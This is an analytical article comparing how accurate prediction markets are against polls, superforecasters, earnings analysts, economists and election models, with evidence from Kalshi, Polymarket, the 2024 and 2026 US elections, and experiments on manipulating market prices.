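Here y and n are the numbers of YES and NO contracts that traders hold, and b controls how much each purchase moves the price. The project set b to 250 and used contracts that paid $100 in play money. Before any contracts are sold, a YES contract costs $50. Someone who then buys 100 YES contracts pays an average of about $55 each and raises the price to $59.87. Buying another 100 would raise the price to about $69.

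A trader who thinks the chance is 60% can therefore buy until the price reaches about $60, even if nobody else is trading. On an order book, the same trader might wait for days without finding a seller.

In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to one with an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the automated market was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against the order book's 0.245 (lower is better), a statistically significant difference. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders. It also lagged soon after a question opened but had nearly caught up by the end. The link between its performance and the number of traders was weak, but it fits Hanson's argument that an automated market maker should help most when few people are trading.

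This may also explain why *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which used order books, found a clear win for team polls, while *Crowd Prediction Systems* found a near tie. However, an automated market maker can lose money to informed traders, which doesn't matter with play money but would require a subsidy on a commercial exchange.

### Stakes, thin trading and tuning

The traders had little financial reason to do research. In the seasons with markets, active participants received a $250 gift certificate, plus another $100 if they returned, regardless of their accuracy. The poll forecasters were paid the same way, so the comparison was fair, but a market with large real-money prizes might have done better. Dana and colleagues reply that earlier research found play-money markets as accurate as real-money ones. That research predates Kalshi and Polymarket, so it can't show how much their larger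 stakes improve a forecast.

Thin trading is a more serious objection. The typical order-book question in the third season had only 80 traders, and ten people placed about a third of all orders in the market that Dana and colleagues studied.

Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, give good evidence that participation affects how accurate prices are. They studied betting on the Queen's Club tennis tournament on Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against one another. In even-numbered years, when the tournament coincided with a major soccer competition, pre-match trades were about 18% less frequent and prices were significantly less accurate, although there was no reason for the tennis to be harder to predict.

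Dana and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own market. Prices did better when the spread was narrow and the question was due to close soon. Their estimates imply that, with no spread, prices and stated beliefs would be equally accurate about three months before a question closed. With a 10-cent spread, prices would be less accurate than stated beliefs until about seven weeks before the close. These figures come from a small play-money market, so the exact timings won't apply elsewhere, but a wide spread on a distant event is a good reason to look for a second forecast.

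The polls' success also depended on the organizers, who needed scored forecasts from earlier seasons to decide how many old answers to drop, how heavily to weight good records and how far to push the average toward 0% or 100%. The market beat the simple average, which had none of these adjustments, in both *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* and the later experiment by Dana and colleagues. A market does some of this weighting automatically, because successful traders end up with more money to trade, while a prediction poll needs someone to keep the records and choose the formula.

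### Free forecasts and real-money prices

Both kinds of forecast are available free online. Metaculus asks people for probabilities, while Manifold runs markets in play money. The tournament shows that forecasts can be good without money at stake, so these sites are an alternative to Kalshi and Polymarket. But the tournament's volunteers were highly educated and motivated, and many received training. A forecast from a few casual users may be much worse.

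Superforecasters have also done well against real-money prices. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Good Judgment's panel with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket, and their forecasts were closer to the outcome on 76% of the days. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells these forecasts. Karvetski also describes the panel as professional, so the comparison doesn't show how well an unpaid public site would do. The 1,756 daily comparisons cover only 25 decisions, and Karvetski does not report whether the difference could be due to chance.

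Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed ForecastBench, a public forecasting test that includes questions from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and Infer. On 57 of these questions, 39 superforecasters had an ordinary Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the sites' own forecasts (lower is better). The superforecasters had seen each site's forecast from ten days earlier, so they had a crowd's estimate to start from. Because the test mixes real-money prices with forecasts made without real money, it can't show which kind was better.

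Improving on a published forecast was also hard on ForecastBench. Dominus examined 527 entries, nearly all from AI systems, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the sites' forecasts. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested, not even the superforecasters. Their lead is statistically significant without that correction, which Dominus considers too strict for them because others had singled them out before the analysis.

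## Company earnings and economic data: markets against professional forecasters

Banks pay analysts to estimate how much profit companies will report each quarter. Investors judge a company by whether it beats the average of those estimates, called the consensus. In September 2025 Polymarket began listing contracts that pay $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the consensus. Each contract uses the consensus from the day it opens, even if analysts later revise their estimates.

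Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied 299 of these contracts from the first two months, 15 September to 15 November 2025, in *Financial Prediction Markets*. Contracts opened on average about eight days before the company reported. The researchers counted any price above 50 cents as a prediction that the company would beat the bar. One day before the announcement, 77% of these predictions were right, compared with 62% for analysts. Gómez-Cram gives the market's figure as 78% in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

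### Turning an estimate into a yes or no

Analysts publish a number, such as $1.25 a share, and don't say whether the company will beat it. When a contract opens, the figure the company must beat equals the analysts' consensus, so the consensus doesn't yet indicate a beat or a miss. The researchers therefore counted a later rise in the consensus, before the announcement, as a prediction of a beat and a fall as a prediction of a miss. This gave them only 171 predictions from analysts, compared with 294 from the market.

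| Prediction | Contracts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market, 7 days before | 139 | 68% |
| Market, 5 days before | 258 | 74% |
| Market, 3 days before | 290 | 76% |
| Market, 1 day before | 294 | 77% |
| Direction of analysts' revisions | 171 | 62% |
| "Beat" every time | 299 | 74% |

We added the last row, which makes the market look much less impressive. Because 74% of the companies beat the bar, someone who knew nothing about them could have scored 74% by always predicting a beat. The market did worse than that seven days out and slightly better one day out. The one-day difference comes entirely from the 55 or so companies for which the market predicted a miss. It was right about roughly three in five of those, a margin that chance could explain.

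The conversion is also unfair to the analysts. Suppose the bar is $1.25 and a few analysts lower their estimates, so the consensus falls to $1.24. The method treats that as a forecast of a miss. But companies usually beat the consensus, so anyone who follows earnings would still expect a beat. Traders can account for this pattern in the price, but the method doesn't adjust the analysts' estimates for it. Berg and colleagues had the same problem when they compared Iowa's prices with raw polls.

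These downward revisions account for nearly all of the reduction in the analysts' score. Companies still beat the bar 64% of the time after a downward revision. They beat it 82% of the time after an upward revision, about as often as when the market price was above 50 cents.

FitzGerald (2026), in *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time*, reported only 43.7% for analysts. The analysts' score is 18 points lower than in the earlier study, while the market's is almost the same, which suggests that the analysts' score depends heavily on how their forecasts are converted. If the rate in FitzGerald's *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time* (2026) applies to the same companies, always predicting a beat would have trailed the market by less than three points.

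Counting right and wrong calls also discards information, because it treats prices of 51 cents and 97 cents as the same prediction. The prices do separate safer companies from riskier ones. The brokerage Wolfe Research found that when Polymarket traders expected a miss, companies missed 44% of the time, compared with a historical 18%, according to JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*. When traders were very confident of a beat, it happened 90% of the time, compared with a norm of 81%. A low price is therefore a useful warning, even though most companies that traders expected to miss did not.

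### Comparing earnings forecasts directly

Gómez-Cram and colleagues also ran a fairer test by turning the market price into an earnings forecast. They assumed that earnings surprises, measured relative to the share price, are spread in the same way for every company. They then moved each forecast up or down until the chance of beating the contract's earnings threshold matched the contract price. A price of 50 cents puts the forecast close to the consensus, and a price of 90 cents puts it well above.

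The market and the analysts were almost equally accurate on this test. The typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 1.29% of the share price for the market and 1.30% for analysts. But the market's forecasts were less biased. Actual earnings exceeded the analysts' forecast 75% of the time and the market's 46% of the time. A reader could correct much of the analysts' bias without a market by adding the amount by which earnings usually exceed the consensus forecast to that forecast.

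The consensus forecast and the prediction market's forecast each contained information that the other lacked. The gap between actual earnings and the consensus explained 3.6% of the variation in share-price moves after announcements. The surprise relative to the prediction market's forecast explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%.

The analysts' consensus may simply be easy to beat. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the startup, Samaya, did better than their estimates in 40 of 50 cases.

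These markets are also small and have a short history. The median contract attracted about $14,000 of trading over its life, and in most hours its price did not change. LeCompte's *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?* describes a later study of 469 contracts, but they still run only from September 2025 to February 2026.

### Reading a ladder of contracts

An earnings contract has a single threshold. For economic data, Kalshi lists several contracts on the same release, each with a different threshold, such as inflation above 0.1%, above 0.2% and above 0.3%. Together, their prices give a probability for every result.

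To find the chance that monthly inflation will be exactly 0.3%, take the price of "above 0.2%" and subtract the price of "above 0.3%". The government publishes the figure to one decimal place, so the first contract pays at 0.3% or more and the second only at 0.4% or more. The difference is what traders will pay for 0.3% itself. Here is an invented ladder:

| Contract | Price | Result | Probability |
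|---|---|---|---|
| | | 0.1% or less | 100 − 90 = 10% |
| Above 0.1% | 90 cents | 0.2% | 90 − 65 = 25% |
| Above 0.2% | 65 cents | 0.3% | 65 − 30 = 35% |
| Above 0.3% | 30 cents | 0.4% | 30 − 8 = 22% |
| Above 0.4% | 8 cents | 0.5% or more | 8% |

The most likely result (the mode) and the median are both 0.3%. The mean is about 0.29% if we treat the two end groups as 0.1% and 0.5%.

Prices on real ladders are less precise. Six days before the April 2025 inflation report, the highest bid on Kalshi for "above 0.3%" was 28 cents and the lowest ask was 32 cents. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents, although another $3,336 worth was available at 33. If each rung's true price could be 2 cents away from the displayed price, the difference between two rungs could be off by 4 percentage points.

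Old prices cause a worse problem. If "above 0.4%" last traded at 33 cents two days ago and "above 0.3%" has since fallen to 30, the subtraction gives a probability of minus 3%. Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, replaced the prices with the closest set that never rises as the threshold goes up, giving more weight to contracts that traded more. In their main results, they also dropped the highest and lowest rungs when a ladder had at least five. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, built each distribution outward from the most likely result so that old prices at the ends could not distort the middle. A reader without software can get most of the benefit by relying on the heavily traded rungs and treating the ends as rough estimates.

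### Kalshi against economists

In a Federal Reserve working paper, Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus. Bloomberg, a financial data company, collects economists' forecasts shortly before each data release. The study uses forecasts from the day of the release and goes back only to 2022, so it covers fewer than 50 monthly releases of each kind. The table shows the average miss in percentage points.

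| | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Kalshi did better only on the main inflation figure, and not by much. Its advantage of 0.018 percentage points is equivalent to being 0.1 points closer on about one release in six. The evidence for this advantage is also fairly weak. The researchers ran 18 tests on these three series, using two measures of error. Kalshi was significantly more accurate in three and the economists in none.

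On the day of each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022, the interest rate with the highest probability on Kalshi was the one the Fed chose. Fed funds futures, the contracts that Wall Street uses to bet on interest rates, missed by an average of 0.01 percentage points. The difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders leaned toward the half-point cut, which the Fed then made.

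We also doubt that a mode and a futures price should be compared in this way. Suppose traders put a 60% chance on a half-point cut and a 40% chance on a quarter-point cut. The mode is 0.50 points, but the mean is 0.40. If the half-point cut happens, the mode has no error and the mean is off by 0.10, though both come from the same beliefs. Futures give a mean, and Kalshi's mean had the same average error as the futures. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi was roughly as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters.

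Swanson and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts with two other surveys, the monthly Blue Chip survey and the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their data run from July 2021 to January 2025 and include 44 inflation releases, 43 unemployment releases, 23 payroll reports and 15 releases of gross domestic product (GDP). They judged Kalshi's forecasts "as good or better" at horizons of up to several months. However, they averaged the errors with their signs, so a forecast that is 0.3 points too high one month and one that is 0.3 points too low the next cancel out. This average can show whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low, but not which are more accurate.

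Most of these markets had little trading. A Fed meeting drew an average of $356,000 in trades across all its contracts, but the median unemployment release drew less than $10,000. On days when an unemployment contract traded, the median amount traded was $48. The GDP record covers only 15 releases, too few to rank the markets against professional forecasters.

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked finance economists whether prediction markets forecast such figures "substantially" better than surveys do. Stefan Nagel thought the markets were probably a little better and clearly more timely. Sydney Ludvigson answered "samples too short", which seems right for every figure except perhaps the main inflation one.

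### Newer information, incentives and the full range of outcomes

A market might do better partly because its price is more current. Tesla announced strong car deliveries at about 9 a.m. on 2 October 2025, and the contract on its earnings rose from 44 to 80 cents within an hour. Analysts raised their estimates later. Tesla's earnings then fell short of the contract's threshold, so the market's faster reaction did not improve its forecast. More generally, Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that price moves tended to come before analysts' revisions in the same direction, although moves over the previous day explained less than 4% of the variation in those revisions.

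These markets can also be slow to react to news. A Polymarket contract on JPMorgan's earnings beating $4.94 a share was trading at about 95 cents when the bank announced a $2.2 billion charge, worth about 64 cents a share, on 7 January 2026. One trader started selling the next day, but the price was still around 90 cents on 10 January. It fell to about 40 cents only after the trader explained the charge in the comments and kept selling. JPMorgan reported $4.63, and the trader made more than $3,500.

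Weather markets provide a much longer record for testing whether prices reflect information sooner than forecasts do. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi ladders for seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast, which later tended to move toward the market. This is better evidence than any of the earnings or economic studies provide, but traders could look at several public forecasts at once, so a fair test would compare the market with a combination of them.

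Some of the newer information may be confidential. According to JBizNews, researchers from London Business School and Yale found that earnings markets were more accurate for companies that used a particular accounting firm.

Incentives better explain the analysts' bias. Analysts need access to company managers, who like to announce that they have beaten expectations, so analysts have a reason to publish slightly low estimates. The share of companies beating the consensus rose from about 45% in 1983 to about 75% in 2025. Traders earn nothing by pleasing managers. Some analysts may just be cautious, but whatever the cause, the market removed most of the bias without making the typical error much smaller. Gomez-Cram credits the accuracy of prediction markets in general to a small minority of skilled traders.

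A ladder's full distribution shows how likely the outcome is to be far from the central forecast, though it doesn't make that forecast more accurate. In July 2025 the Blue Chip consensus for that year's GDP growth was 1.4%, while Kalshi's ladder implied a nearly 40% chance of growth below 1%. A business deciding whether to hire might care more about that probability than about the consensus. Some surveys also collect probabilities, but only every few weeks or months.

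Diercks and colleagues also found that low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than the ladders implied. Traders may pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, as people do for insurance, which would make high inflation and high unemployment look more likely than they are.

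## The 2024 US presidential election

Going into the 2024 election, Polymarket's price implied a 58% chance that Donald Trump would beat Kamala Harris, according to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling*. Nate Silver's statistical model finished at 50–50. Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226. Many people concluded that prediction markets had beaten the pollsters, and this result did more than any other to make the markets famous.

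### Market prices and polling models

A polling model averages the polls and uses their past errors to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. The three main models in 2024 came from FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter. Silver was also a paid adviser to Polymarket.

A contract on Harris winning cost 29 cents when Joe Biden left the race on 21 July and 39 cents a week later (Confino, 2024, *Polymarket users have wagered $3.2 billion on the outcome of the election*). From mid-August, market prices implied a better chance for Trump than the forecasting models did. On 15 October, Polymarket gave Trump a 57.7% chance of winning (Fortune, 2024).

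*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares daily forecasts from 7 October to 5 November, roughly the first month in which Kalshi could list election contracts.

| Source | Average chance of a Trump win | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 |
| Betfair | about 58% | 0.176 |
| British bookmakers | about 58% | 0.179 |
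| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | 50–51% | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 50–51% | 0.252 |
| The Economist | 50–51% | 0.252 |

Every market had a better (lower) Brier score than every model. But because Trump won, the scores do little more than rank the markets and models by the chance of winning they gave him.

### What one election can prove

Because Trump won, a forecast that gave him a 60% chance has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). If Harris had won, the 50% forecast would have scored better.

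The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* calculates how much the result should change a person's mind. Its writer had been 90% confident that the forecasters near 50% were right and Polymarket was wrong. A Trump win is 1.2 times as likely if his true chance is 60% as if it is 50%. The result therefore lowers the odds in favor of the 50% forecast from 9:1 to 7.5:1, and the writer's confidence from 90% to 88%. Someone who was undecided would become only about 55% confident in the market.

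Even if 60% were the correct probability every time, it would take an average of about 150 presidential elections, or 600 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

As with the Iowa polls, counting each day separately doesn't provide more evidence, because all 30 days share one outcome. The state results also add little. Kalshi's prices scored better than FiveThirtyEight and The Economist in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so a forecaster who was a few points more favorable to him everywhere would also have scored better. Based on this election, Hughes-Berheim (2025) suggested that markets such as Polymarket could be used to predict presidential races, but called for more research. The evidence from this election is too weak to justify much confidence in that idea.

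Other contracts make the markets look less impressive. On 15 October, Polymarket's prices gave Harris a 61.9% chance of winning the popular vote, which Trump also won. Polymarket's forecasts that day score 0.18 on the presidency and 0.39 on the popular vote. The average is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both questions. In 2016, PredictIt priced Trump at 22 cents the day before he won. Like the famous example, these are selective and prove little about markets in general.

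### Less prominent races

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, also doubted that an average of daily Brier scores is a fair test, because it can reward a model for a mistake that happens to favor the eventual winner. Silver's model is a likely example. It assumed that the Democratic convention in August would lift Harris briefly in the polls, so it lowered her numbers by one or two points. The lift didn't happen, so Trump's chances in the model rose for two weeks and then fell back. Anyone who understood the adjustment could have predicted the reversal, but the temporary rise still improved the model's score because Trump won.

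Sethi and colleagues instead tested whether a trader who believed a model's forecasts would have made money betting on them at Polymarket's prices. No model passed this test for the presidency. Some passed it convincingly in less prominent races, which included 11 Senate and 13 House contests.

Crane and Strumpf found a similar pattern on Kalshi. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Races | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
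|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 battleground states | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | – |

Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts at Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees. Kalshi opened these House contracts only six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $10.1 million for the Senate races. Thin trading could explain the poor prices, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

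FiveThirtyEight had also been more accurate than Polymarket, PredictIt and Manifold in the 2022 midterms, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. Sethi told Undark that "the jury is still out" on markets and models, which fits these mixed results.

### 2,500 markets on four exchanges

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket over the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of those on Polymarket, the largest exchange.

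This measure counts how often the outcome with the higher price happened. Like the count of right and wrong calls on company earnings, it doesn't account for how high that price was. A 60-cent contract that doesn't pay out counts as a failure, even though four in ten such contracts shouldn't pay out if the price is accurate.

An exchange can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still have a low success rate. If it lists 100 contracts at 67 cents and 67 of them pay out, its calibration is perfect and its success rate is 67%. Another exchange that lists 100 contracts at 93 cents, of which 93 pay out, is equally well calibrated, but its success rate is 93% because it listed easier questions.

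The measure can also overstate an exchange's accuracy. Suppose an exchange divides the winning margin into ten ranges and the contract for each range trades at 10 cents. Nine of the ten contracts will count as successes, although the prices contain no information about which range is most likely.

The exchanges listed different questions, with Kalshi and especially Polymarket offering more contracts on matters such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). These niche markets were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

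PredictIt was no more accurate than Kalshi in the four races where Crane and Strumpf could compare them on the same contracts and days. In Georgia and Wisconsin, PredictIt's average Brier score was 0.193 and Kalshi's was 0.182. In the Arizona and Ohio Senate races, PredictIt's average was 0.119 and Kalshi's was 0.117. Four races are too few to show which exchange is better, but they give no reason to prefer PredictIt's price for an ordinary election question.

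The third version of *Prediction Markets?* keeps the same three percentages but specifies that they describe prices on election eve across all active political markets. It no longer says that accuracy "fell" on Kalshi and Polymarket, and it adds a suggestion that traders often react to the market's own movements as well as to political news.

In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, said the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He argued that calibration is the right test and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. Clinton replied that the study's main finding was that exchanges priced similar contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. He said the study was not really about accuracy.

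Such is right that the success rate is a poor measure of accuracy. But good calibration doesn't rebut Clinton's reply, because two exchanges can each be well calibrated over many events and still give different probabilities for the same event.

### Different prices for the same outcome

If two exchanges sell the same contract at different prices, a trader can profit without knowing anything about the election. At the average prices for the last month, a Trump contract cost 53 cents on PredictIt and a Harris contract cost about 40.5 cents on Polymarket. Together they cost 93.5 cents and would pay a dollar if either candidate won. Trades like this, known as arbitrage, should push the prices together.

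The price gap lasted because it was hard to exploit on a large scale. PredictIt's $850 limit let a trader buy about 1,600 Trump contracts, for a total profit of about $104 before fees. Polymarket officially barred US customers. The average gap between Kalshi and Polymarket was only 2.4 cents, which had to cover the costs of trading on both and of tying up money until the payout.

Clinton and Huang also checked whether the prices of the Trump and Harris contracts added up to a dollar. They did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when prices should have been converging. However, this test counts even a total of 99 cents as a failure, and a one-cent gap may be too small to cover the cost of the trades.

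They also found signs of overreaction. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next, or the reverse. But about half of the markets would show some such tendency by chance if price changes were random. Trades that alternate between the bid and the ask can also produce it when nobody has changed their mind.

Yang (2026) found clearer evidence in how Polymarket's price responded to particular events. Trump's price jumped after his June debate with Biden, but most of the jump later reversed. His price also rose after the attempt to assassinate him, and that increase lasted. Biden's withdrawal led to heavy trading in both directions but little overall change in price. Traders may therefore overreact to some news, but a jump won't necessarily reverse.

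Crane and Strumpf describe Kalshi and Polymarket as tracking each other closely. This seems to contradict Clinton and Huang, but both can be right, because two prices can stay within a few cents of each other for a month while their small daily movements are barely correlated. A reader can reasonably rely on the general level of the price, especially when several exchanges agree, but a one-day change of a cent or two on a single exchange probably means nothing.

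### Did the traders' politics raise Trump's price?

Before the election, critics argued that the markets favored Trump because their traders were mostly young men. Crane and Strumpf tested this with anonymized records that Kalshi gave them. About 86% of its election traders were men, and just over half were under 30. But most of the money came from Democratic areas. Weighted by the amount traded, the average trader's home zip code had voted 28% Republican.

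The table groups traders by how many trades they made. The Trump column covers the two main presidential contracts, and the returns are after fees.

| Trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Trump | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
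| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Among people who made 100 trades or fewer, those from more Republican areas put more of their money on Republicans. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Crane and Strumpf found no detectable link between these traders' bets and the politics of their home areas after weighting traders by the money they traded. Most of the money in this group came from people who bought both sides of the contract and so had little stake in who won.

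This supports Forsythe and colleagues' explanation of the Iowa market, that a few active traders keep the price reasonable despite everyone else's biases. But although the records show that Kalshi's customers didn't distort its price, they don't show where that price came from. It may have followed Polymarket's, and Crane and Strumpf had no comparable data on Polymarket's traders.

Traders did poorly overall. About 95% of them were in the three groups that lost more than 9 cents per dollar traded, although 42% of all traders made some profit. People who made only one trade did especially badly, partly because most of their money was on Harris. The table doesn't prove that trading more improves results, because people who lose their first bet may stop, and repeated buying and selling spreads any gain or loss over more dollars traded.

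### The French trader

On 18 October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Polymarket accounts had together bet about $30 million on Trump, as Sherwood News recounts. The accounts belonged to a Frenchman who called himself Théo and had once worked as a trader in the United States. He said his intent was "just making money" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

Théo thought the polls were missing Trump voters who didn't want to admit their choice. He had noticed that Trump did better in polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote, according to The Block. The idea is that people who hide their own choice may reveal it when asked about their neighbors. He paid the polling company YouGov to ask this question in a private survey.

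He had bet $30 million before he hired YouGov, according to an article reposted by Grey Swan Fraternity. When the results arrived at the end of October, he sold nearly all his liquid assets and raised his stake to $80 million across 11 accounts. *Gambler hits US$85mil jackpot betting on Trump win* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the stake at $70 million and the profit at $85 million. These figures imply that he paid roughly 45 to 48 cents for each dollar of payout. That is less than the price of the main Trump contract, probably because he also bet on less likely outcomes, such as Trump winning the popular vote.

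DL News reported that at one point he held more than 20% of all YES contracts on Trump, while the largest holder of Harris contracts had 7%. Confino cites a Bloomberg finding that 1% of Polymarket's users had caused a late-October rise in Trump's price.

It is unclear how far Théo moved the price. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged one to two points above those of Betfair and the bookmakers, and 2.4 points above Kalshi's. If his buying affected only Polymarket, those gaps are a rough guide to its effect. If traders elsewhere copied Polymarket's price, the effect could have been larger. But Trump's price was 57.7% on 15 October and about 58% just before the vote, although Théo bet at least $40 million more in between. Either other traders were willing to sell to him at about that price, or news offset his buying.

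Sethi suggested that somebody was manipulating the market, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* also concludes that Théo seems to have wanted profit. His private poll is a good example of how a market is supposed to work, because the chance to win millions gave him a reason to pay for information that nobody else had. Still, one win doesn't show that the neighbor question works, and he had placed a large part of his bet before he saw the answers.

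A similar trader was wrong in 2012. On Intrade, one person placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million over two weeks, according to research by Rothschild and Sethi described in Undark. At the time, no one could have told from the price whether a large trader was well informed or mistaken.

### Experiments on manipulation

Researchers have deliberately tried to move betting prices to see how quickly other traders correct them. Rasooly and Rozzi review earlier attempts in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). In 1998, Colin Camerer reported placing large bets at racetracks and canceling them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related Iowa markets on the 2000 election and found no lasting effect. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded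 that manipulation had little effect on prices after a short transition.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, using 817 play-money markets. For each market, they chose at random whether to buy YES until the price rose five percentage points, buy NO until it fell five points, or do nothing. This created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the YES and NO groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully reversed these price changes.

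| Time since the bet | Remaining gap (points) | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders learning from the price. Someone who sees 55% instead of 50% may infer that others know something, and so be less inclined to bet against the price.

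Traders reversed 47% of the change within a week when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% for other questions, though this difference was only weakly significant. They also corrected faster in markets with more traders, reversing 33% within a week compared with 17% in markets with fewer.

Play money did not seem to cause the slow correction. In a second experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in each direction. The gap shrank but was still visible six days later. The bets cost an average of $15.72 each.

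These results can't be applied directly to a presidential contract with billions of dollars in trading. The play-money markets averaged only 27 traders when the bets were made, and Manifold uses an automated market maker instead of an order book. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a change of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more and traders might assume that anyone who spent so much knew something, but nobody has tested this. In a presidential race, however, traders can check a suspicious price against polls, models and several exchanges.

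The danger is clearer in obscure markets, where a few dollars may shift the price by several points for weeks. CNN and CNBC have agreed to show Kalshi's prices, which makes moving those prices more tempting. The political scientist Andy Hall, whose work Good Authority discusses, advises news organizations to consider how much trading produced a price before they report it.

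## The 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Their Senate wins included Texas, Ohio and South Carolina, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Contracts on control of Congress had favored the Democrats. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told Reuters that the midterms were "the first true prediction markets election".

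Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, put the Democrats at 255 to 260 House seats on 5 November, counting projected wins, with 218 needed for a majority. Morris also collected the final forecasts from the markets and the main polling models. Morris works for FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting site in its first year, and is therefore assessing the site's own model.

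| Forecast | Democratic House | Brier score | Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Four other models gave Democrats a lower chance of winning the House: 92% to 93% from The Economist and Split Ticket, 89% from VoteHub and 84% from Decision Desk HQ. The Economist rated the Senate about even. The markets' figures vary slightly depending on when they were checked. *The House Won, Sort Of* (Wilson, 2026) gives Kalshi's prices going into Election Day as about 93% and 74%.

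On the House, the markets therefore did worse than two models and better than the rest. But as in 2024, these scores only rank the forecasters by the chance they gave the winner. The result barely helps anyone choose between FiftyPlusOne and Kalshi. If the two chambers' results were independent, FiftyPlusOne's forecasts would imply a 77% chance of Democrats winning both, and Kalshi's prices 71%. Someone who started out undecided would then be 52% confident in FiftyPlusOne. The chambers tend to move together, so the real gain in confidence is probably smaller. The Senate result is stronger evidence against The Economist's even odds. Someone undecided between those odds and Kalshi's price would end up about 60% confident in Kalshi.

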